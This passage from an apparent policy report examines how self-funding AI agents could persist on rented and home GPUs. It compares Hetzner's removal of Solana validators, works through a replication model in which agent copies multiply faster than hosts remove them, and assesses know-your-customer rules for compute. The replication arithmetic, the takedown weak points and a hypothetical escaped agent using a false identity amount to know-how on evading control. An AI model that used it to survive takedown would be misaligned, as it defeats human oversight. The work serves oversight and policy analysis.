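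Hetzner had written on Reddit that August that its terms of service prohibited crypto mining and anything "even remotely related", according to *Ethereum Could Get Kicked Off Cloud Host* (2022). This included staking, in which people lock up tokens to back a validator. The discussion at the time was about Ethereum, because Hetzner hosted roughly 10% of the network's nodes.

CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* (2022) describes a screenshot, shared on 2 November, in which Hetzner asked a validator to remove its Solana software. More than 1,000 validators went offline overnight. According to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*, offline validators' share of stake reached 22%, the highest since May. Those validators and the people who had staked tokens with them stopped earning rewards.

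Unchained confirms that the blockchain kept running. Solana needs validators with about two thirds of the stake to agree on transactions, so it would have stopped if hosts had removed roughly another 12% of the stake. Counting validators instead of stake would have made the risk look greater, because the validators on Hetzner held less stake than average. CryptoPotato (2022) cites an August count by Sam Padilla, who found about 40% of validators on Hetzner but only about 20% of the stake.

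Solana executives urged the operators to switch to hosts that welcome crypto customers. CryptoPotato reports that many validators were soon running again at rival cloud companies.

Hetzner relied on its own contract, so it needed no court order for this. It had complete power over each of its servers, but its power over Solana was limited because most of the stake was hosted elsewhere and other hosts were willing to take the customers.

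#### How an agent differs from a validator

An agent would be harder than a validator for a host to identify, because it has no reason to announce what it is. Validators announce their network addresses so that others can connect to them, which is presumably how Padilla could count them from outside.

An agent may also find it harder than a Solana validator to recover from losing its server. A validator on a new server can download the blockchain's records from other validators, but an agent that kept its only copy on the old server has no other copy to download. The validators also had human operators, who could read Hetzner's message, open an account elsewhere and move the software.

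A hosting company can stop an agent without knowing it exists. A node provider on Akash earns crypto by renting out its machines, which a host with terms as broad as Hetzner's might consider a breach. If the host removed the provider, every job running on those servers would stop at once. Akash's notice periods wouldn't prevent this, because they bind only the provider and the renter.

### Homenode: GPUs in people's homes

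Akash's Homenode programme could reduce the network's dependence on datacenters. Akash opened early access on 25 February 2026 to owners of RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards. Owners install a special operating system from a USB stick, and the computer then starts in a locked-down environment. They can keep a normal operating system on the same computer and switch between the two. Akash also invited people with small colocated setups and old mining hardware, so some Homenode machines may still be in datacenters.

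Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, presents the programme as protection against attacks like those on datacenters in the Arabian Gulf. She argues that if a datacenter in the Middle East goes down, home computers in Seoul and Frankfurt keep running. Homenode was still in testing then, so this describes the plan rather than the network's actual performance.

Nobody who wants to stop an agent in a home has to deal with a datacenter, but three other parties could end the job.

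- **The householder** can unplug the computer or restart it in its normal system. They probably can't see what the job does, and they may lose patience with it for ordinary reasons such as noise, heat or wanting to play a game.
- **The internet provider** can disconnect the home. It knows the customer's name and address, and some home internet contracts forbid customers from running servers. If the agent's traffic causes complaints, they may reach the householder first.
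- **Overclock Labs** can close the householder's account and remove the computer from the programme without notice, under the Homenode terms. It requires the householder's name, email address and wallet address.

Each home computer also joins a regional cluster. The cluster's operator, not the householder, probably chooses which jobs to accept. The operator could be Overclock Labs itself.

Control of Homenode is therefore more centralised than its hardware. A power cut or a reluctant householder affects one computer, but Overclock Labs could remove every home computer from the programme. A court that wanted to stop an agent on Homenode could start with the company instead of searching for the home where the agent is running.

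#### Which models can run at home

Javed describes Homenode as built for inference. The main limit is the graphics card's memory, because the model's parameters should fit into it:

$$M \approx \frac{P \times b}{8}$$

Here $M$ is the memory in gigabytes, $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $b$ is the bits used to store each parameter. Many open-weight models work acceptably at four bits, so each billion parameters takes about half a gigabyte. The table applies this formula to three models that, according to Javed, Akash's own inference service, AkashML, offered at launch. It includes the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card that Homenode also accepts.

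| Model | Memory at four bits | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) | RTX 6000 Ada (48 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 15 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Llama 3.3-70B | About 35 GB | Too large | Too large | Fits |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | About 336 GB | Too large | Too large | Too large |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a card that barely fits the parameters could still run out of memory on a long prompt.

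An agent could run a fairly small model on one gaming card, much like the one Hu and Rong describe on a Mac Mini. To run DeepSeek V3, it would need at least five 80 GB H100s, which it would have to find in a datacenter. Home computers are too far apart to share one model efficiently, because the model's parts constantly exchange data and home connections are slower than those inside a datacenter. The agents most likely to earn enough to pay their rent may therefore still depend on datacenters.

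### When copies appear faster than hosts remove them

Qu and colleagues write the condition for a family of copies to last as an inequality:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$ is the rate at which new working copies start, and $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$ is the rate at which others remove them.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose each copy earns $15 a day and pays $10 a day for its machine. Starting another copy costs $100, or ten days' rent in advance. Each copy runs for 30 days on average before a provider removes it. The copies keep their savings in a shared wallet, so they don't lose money when they lose a machine.

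Each copy saves $5 a day, enough to pay for a new copy every 20 days. Over its 30 days, it pays for 1.5 successors on average. The condition holds because copies are added faster than they are removed, and the family doubles about every six weeks.

| Case | Days between new copies | Average life of a copy | Successors per copy | Does the family persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20 | 30 days | 1.5 | Yes |
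| Rent rises by 38% | 115 | 30 days | 0.26 | No |
| Finding a free GPU takes 40 days | 40 | 30 days | 0.75 | No |
| Providers remove copies after 10 days | 20 | 10 days | 0.5 | No |
| Providers remove copies after 60 days | 20 | 60 days | 3 | Yes |

#### Price

A rise in rent slows the family's growth because each copy saves less and the next one costs more to start. At $13.80 a day, a copy saves $1.20 a day and needs $138 to start another, which takes 115 days to save. The family would therefore shrink even if providers took 60 days to remove each copy.

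A 38% rise in GPU rental prices is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rental price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by that much, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Prices for the gaming cards that a small agent might rent may have changed differently.

#### Scarcity

The same article describes on-demand GPUs as sold out. In that case, a copy in the example still saves $100 every 20 days, but it can spend the money only when a machine becomes available.

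GPU scarcity can also shorten how long a copy of an agent keeps running. A provider with empty machines loses money by closing a lease, but one with a queue of customers can replace the agent the same day, so it has less reason to ignore a complaint.

#### Slow handling of complaints

With the other assumptions unchanged, the family grows if copies last longer than 20 days on average and shrinks if they last less than that. Within those 20 days, somebody has to notice the agent doing harm, work out which machine it runs on and send a complaint, and the provider has to read the complaint and shut the agent down. If a provider on Akash decided to remove a copy after 30 days but then honoured a 30-day notice period, the copy would last for 60 days and pay for three successors.

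Replacing a lost machine could be much faster than this. Javed describes AkashGuard, which won third place at a hackathon in February 2026. It checks running services every 30 seconds and uses Llama 3.3-70B to diagnose failures. When its confidence exceeds 70%, it closes the failed deployment, accepts a new provider's bid and waits until the replacement works. Its developers built it to repair outages, but it might not distinguish an outage from a provider removing a service on purpose. AkashGuard shows that software can automate one part of replication, but it doesn't earn the money to pay for the replacement.

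#### Removing many copies at once

The inequality compares average rates, but a host can remove many copies at once. Suppose the family has 60 copies, with 40% of them on one host. If that host acted as Hetzner did, 36 copies would remain the next morning. At the starting case's growth rate, the family would need about a month to recover. If all 60 copies rented through one io.net account, io.net could cut them all off by closing that account.

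The shared wallet creates a similar weakness. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer with access to it could withdraw the money and prevent further copies. If the savings were in USDC, Circle could also prevent further copies by blocking one address.

Separate wallets avoid this but slow growth. A copy that disappeared on day 19 might take $95 of savings with it. If every copy lasted exactly 30 days, each would start one successor on day 20 and disappear before it could afford another, so the family would replace itself without growing.

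The income assumption is also optimistic. An agent that charges one cent per sale needs 1,500 sales a day to earn $15, far more than the agents on build or die reported. Copies that earn less than their rent will shut down even if no one complains to a host.

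## Know-your-customer rules for rented compute

A know-your-customer rule would require sellers to establish who a customer is before renting out a machine, whereas a host can remove an agent's copies only after finding them. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for rented compute in January 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is about foreign hackers who rent US servers, use them for theft or espionage, and move to other servers before investigators catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. The document is not about AI agents, but an agent that moves from one node provider to the next would cause investigators much the same trouble.

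### What the proposed rule requires

The rule would apply to "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. Virtual machines, whole physical servers and free trials count. A GPU rented on Akash, io.net or Dispersed fits this definition. Render's original service probably doesn't, because customers can submit only scenes to be rendered.

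A US provider is any US person who offers such a product, including a US reseller. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. The definition has no minimum size. Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program with these steps:

1. Find out whether the customer is a US person. If the customer is a company, the provider must also ask about anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least 25% of it. If they are all US persons, the remaining steps don't apply.
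2. Collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details before opening the account. The payment details can be a crypto wallet address. The provider must also record the IP addresses that the customer uses.
3. Verify the information, with documents or by other means, until the provider can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is.
4. If verification fails, follow a written procedure for refusing, restricting, monitoring or closing the account.
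5. Keep the records for at least two years after the customer last used the account or the provider closed it.

Providers would certify their customer identification programs to the Commerce Department every year and report how many foreign accounts they had not verified. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. The department could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country that many hackers operate from.

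The proposed rule defines a customer as an individual or an entity, such as a company or a trust, and an AI agent is neither. If a person or company is responsible for the agent, the provider can treat them as the customer. If nobody is, the agent can't truthfully give a name or address. Read literally, the rule might not cover such an agent, since it requires checks on foreign persons and the agent isn't a person. But the provider couldn't establish that it was dealing with a US person either, so a cautious provider would probably turn the agent away.

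The exemption for US persons also leaves a large gap. An American who set up an agent and rented its first machine would only have to convince the provider that they were American. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to check that claim, but it wouldn't have to collect and keep the rest of the information.

### How it would apply to the marketplaces

| Party | Would the rule apply? | Reason |
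|---|---|---|
| io.net | Yes | A US company that rents out computing through its own accounts |
| Overclock Labs, for Console customers and the GPUs it rents | Probably | A US company that acts as a provider or reseller |
| Akash node provider in the United States | Probably | A US person who offers computing, whatever the size |
| Akash node provider abroad with its own machines | No | Not a US person |
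| Akash node provider abroad that rents servers from a US company | Indirectly | A foreign reseller, which the US company would have to supervise |
| Akash's marketplace software | No | Not a person or an organisation |

The rule would mainly require io.net to collect and verify foreign users' names, addresses and phone numbers at sign-up. For customers who pay through x402, io.net already has another required item, the wallet address.

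An Akash provider would find it harder to comply, because the rule would require it to know a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, and it knows only the renter's wallet address when it bids. The proposal defines an account as a "formal business relationship" with recorded transactions. A lease may meet that definition, since the blockchain records every lease and the provider receives money for supplying a machine, though a provider could argue otherwise.

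If a lease does count, US providers could comply by bidding only on orders from wallets whose owners they have already checked. A company such as Overclock Labs could check owners for all of them and publish a list of approved wallets. Akash would then remain an open auction for anyone on the list, but a self-funding agent without a sponsor would have to rely on providers outside the United States.

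The marketplace software has no duty under the proposal, because only a person or organisation can write an identification program and name somebody to manage it. The AKT holders who vote on changes don't own the machines or rent them out, though a regulator could try to treat them as a provider because the proposal's definition of an entity includes a "group". Where no company runs the marketplace, the duty would therefore fall on the individual machine owners, who have the least money and staff to carry it out.

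#### What a check would cost

The Commerce Department estimates that a firm would spend $9,440 to develop a know-your-customer program, at least $4,872 a year to update it, and about $39 to check each new account. These sums are reasonable for a cloud company but not for someone renting out one gaming card. An RTX 4090 rented all year at Akash's average price brings in about $3,150, which is less than the annual update would cost. Checking one new account would use up the rent from 108 hours.

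Someone renting out a computer at home would presumably spend less time on the paperwork than the managers and lawyers in the estimate. Even so, most owners of one or two cards would have to stop serving unknown customers, pay somebody else to check them, or break the rule. The department's count of affected firms ranges from 25 cloud companies to 1,837 firms if every US telecommunications reseller also resells computing. Neither figure includes people who rent out computers at home.

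### Where the proposal stands

No final rule seems to have followed. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the rule as a proposal in 2026. VOVE ID sells identity checks and has an interest in telling cloud companies about new duties, so it is unlikely to have missed a final rule.

The proposal, which implements two executive orders, has also lost part of its legal basis. Executive Order 13984, from 2021, calls for identity checks on foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, from 2023, called for reports when a foreign customer trains a large AI model and for identity checks by foreign resellers. A March 2026 Federal Register notice continued the national emergency behind both orders for another year but listed the 2023 order as revoked. The Commerce Department could therefore still issue the basic identity rule, but it would need other authority for the parts that came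 only from the 2023 order.

### Duties that already apply

#### Sanctions

US sanctions law already applies to every US person involved in renting out compute, from the marketplace io.net to someone renting out a gaming card at home. They may not do business with anyone on the government's sanctions list, and they can face civil penalties even if they didn't know whom they were dealing with. But the law doesn't require GPU owners to ask every renter for a name, and screening wallet addresses doesn't catch new addresses.

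Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* reports that a later order limited cyber sanctions to foreign persons. The government can't use those sanctions against an American who launches a harmful agent, so it would have to rely on ordinary criminal or civil law.

#### Export controls

Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but have largely not restricted their rental. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, explains that the Commerce Department doesn't consider cloud computing an export, and that cloud companies have relied on this for nearly twenty years. A node provider in Texas therefore doesn't normally need an export licence to rent an H100 to a stranger abroad.

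The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. According to VOVE ID, the licence conditions now include know-your-customer requirements. These requirements concern chips going to China, so they don't give a US node provider any new duty towards its renters.

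#### European hosting rules

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, including cloud computing. A host isn't liable for a customer's illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Hosts must give the public a way to report illegal content, and courts and authorities can order them to act against it or to hand over information about a customer. The act bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

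An Akash provider in Frankfurt would probably count as a host. If somebody reported that an agent on its machine was running a fraudulent website, the provider would have good reason to end the lease. It wouldn't have the same reason if somebody reported only that the agent had no human owner, because lacking an owner doesn't make the agent's content illegal.

The act requires larger online marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses to collect the sellers' names, addresses and identity documents, but it doesn't require hosts in general to verify their customers. If the marketplace rule applied to a GPU marketplace, the marketplace would have to identify the owners of the machines, not the renters.

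### Bills and draft rules of 2026

Most of the US proposals from 2026 concern China's access to advanced chips. None of them is aimed at AI agents as customers.

The Remote Access Security Act has progressed furthest. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has not yet passed it, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. According to Wise, the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips, require licences for it and impose penalties.

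NDTV Profit also reports that Nvidia has warned its customers about the bill and will no longer sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. A chipmaker can therefore influence who rents its products without a new law. Buyers must know where their renters come from to meet Nvidia's condition, and a marketplace that identifies renters only by wallet address would struggle to prove that it complied. But Nvidia would probably enforce such a condition against large cloud companies first, since it has no direct dealings with the owner of a second-hand gaming card.

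*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the milder Cloud Security Act on 26 June. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A provider that knows nothing about its renters would have little to report.

The department also withdrew a broader draft rule in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The draft would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to any country. An official called it preliminary.

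### Checks aimed at the largest customers

Researchers have proposed checks designed for AI, but these are aimed at companies that train the most capable models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), borrows the idea from banking. It asks the US government to do four things:

- set a threshold of computing power that captures high-risk frontier development and adjust it over time
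- tell compute providers which records to keep and which customers to report
- build up enough expertise to run the scheme
- persuade other countries to adopt similar rules

The argument for the scheme is that rented computing is easier to control than chips. A company can't easily take back a chip it has sold, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time. The scheme deliberately leaves out small customers, since the threshold is meant to spare developers who aren't working on frontier AI.

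GovAI's *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that compute providers do more to enforce AI rules, in four roles. The table applies these roles to two marketplaces.

| Role | What the provider does | On io.net | On Akash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects AI systems and infrastructure from attack | io.net and the GPU owner | Mainly the node provider |
| Record keeper | Keeps information that regulators may need | io.net | The blockchain records leases, but not names |
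| Verifier | Checks what customers are doing | io.net, from usage and payments | The node provider, for its own machines only |
| Enforcer | Acts against customers who break the rules | io.net | The node provider |

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can work out how much computing a job has used, and whether it is training a model or running one, from information they mostly already have, so a verifier wouldn't have to read the customer's data. This method might work even on a machine with a TEE, which doesn't hide how much computing a job uses.

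Measurements of a rented GPU would do little to expose a self-funding agent. An agent running an open-weight model produces ordinary inference traffic, as does a small company running a customer-service chatbot. The two differ in who receives the earnings and who makes the decisions, which GPU measurements don't show.

### Why a training threshold misses the agent

The proposed US rule has two parts that treat small customers differently. The identity check would apply even to a foreign customer renting a single GPU. The reporting duty would apply only when a foreign customer trained a model that met technical conditions, which the Commerce Department planned to publish later. Executive Order 14110 had used $10^{26}$ operations as its interim threshold.

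The time a renter needs to reach the threshold is:

$$T = \frac{C}{n \times p}$$

Here $C$ is the threshold in operations, $n$ is the number of GPUs, and $p$ is the number of operations each GPU performs per second. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. The table assumes that it always runs at this speed. Real training is slower, so it would take longer than the table shows.

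| Renter | H100s | Time to reach $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with one GPU | 1 | About 3,200 years |
| Agent with eight GPUs | 8 | About 400 years |
| Somebody who rents as many GPUs as Akash had in June 2026 | 249 | About 13 years |
| Somebody who rents as many GPUs as io.net advertises | 10,000 | About 116 days |
| A company with a very large training cluster | 100,000 | About 12 days |

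The third and fourth rows are generous, because many of the GPUs on both networks are weaker than an H100.

Eight H100s can perform about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations in a 30-day month, so the threshold would have to be almost 5,000 times lower to cover an agent running on them. It would then also cover every laboratory and start-up that rented eight H100s for a month, but still not an agent running on one RTX 4090.

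The agent's work may not count toward even a low reporting threshold. The proposed rule defines training as a process by which a model learns from data. An agent that downloads a finished model and runs it isn't training, so it could run indefinitely without triggering a report. An agent that adjusted its own model would be training, but on a few GPUs it would remain far below any limit designed for frontier developers.

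### Should sellers check small customers too?

Any rule meant to catch self-funding agents would have to cover small rentals. The main benefit would be linking every account to a verified person. A court that wanted to stop an agent could then start with that person instead of following a wallet from provider to provider. An agent with no sponsor would lose access to the companies that complied. People might also hesitate to lend their identity to a program they couldn't control.

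#### Privacy

The loss of privacy would be considerable, because nearly all of the people a seller checked would be ordinary customers. They would have to give a home address to rent a GPU for an afternoon. On a network of independent owners, the seller might be a stranger with a gaming computer, who would have to store customers' addresses securely for at least two years. If a single company such as io.net did the checks, fewer people would have access to the information, but thieves could steal more of it at once.

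The Commerce Department made some concessions to these worries. After hearing from the public, it dropped the idea of requiring national identification numbers. The proposal also allows only people who need the records to access them.

#### False identities

Commenters on the department's first notice, in 2021, generally supported checking all customers, but some expected the rule to fail because hackers know how to avoid identity checks. Under the proposal, a provider needs only a reasonable belief about who the customer is and can choose its own methods. A small, inexperienced seller would probably be easier to deceive than a bank.

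This objection is stronger for criminals than for the agents described so far. Those agents have human creators who mostly publicise what they are doing, and an identity check would usually find the right person. An agent that had escaped its creator's control might use somebody else's identity, and the check would then give investigators the wrong name. The provider would still have a clear reason to close the account once the fraud was discovered.

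#### Movement to other countries

The proposed rule wouldn't bind foreign companies with their own machines, and it expressly excludes the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Some commenters in 2021 predicted that foreign customers would leave US companies if the department began restricting accounts. A human customer who leaves has to find a new supplier and move their work. On Akash, providers in several countries can bid in the same auction, so a renter refused by American providers might find a German one within minutes.

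An international agreement would reduce this problem, which is why both GovAI proposals call for one. An agreement covering a few dozen large cloud companies would be easier to reach than one covering everyone who owns a good graphics card.

#### How strict the checks would have to be

Identity checks can limit the number of agents without excluding all of them. The earlier family of copies, which each ran for 30 days, would shrink if checks left so few willing providers that finding a machine took more than 30 days, but it would keep growing if they delayed each copy by only a day or two. Akash has a few hundred GPUs, so losing all its American providers could noticeably lengthen the search, especially when GPUs are scarce.

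A rule that applied only to new accounts wouldn't affect a single agent that already has a machine and pays its rent on time, unless the agent had to move. The proposed rule also covers existing accounts and requires providers to recheck their customers' information periodically. A provider that had rented to a wallet for months would have to ask who controlled it, and could end the lease if it got no satisfactory answer.
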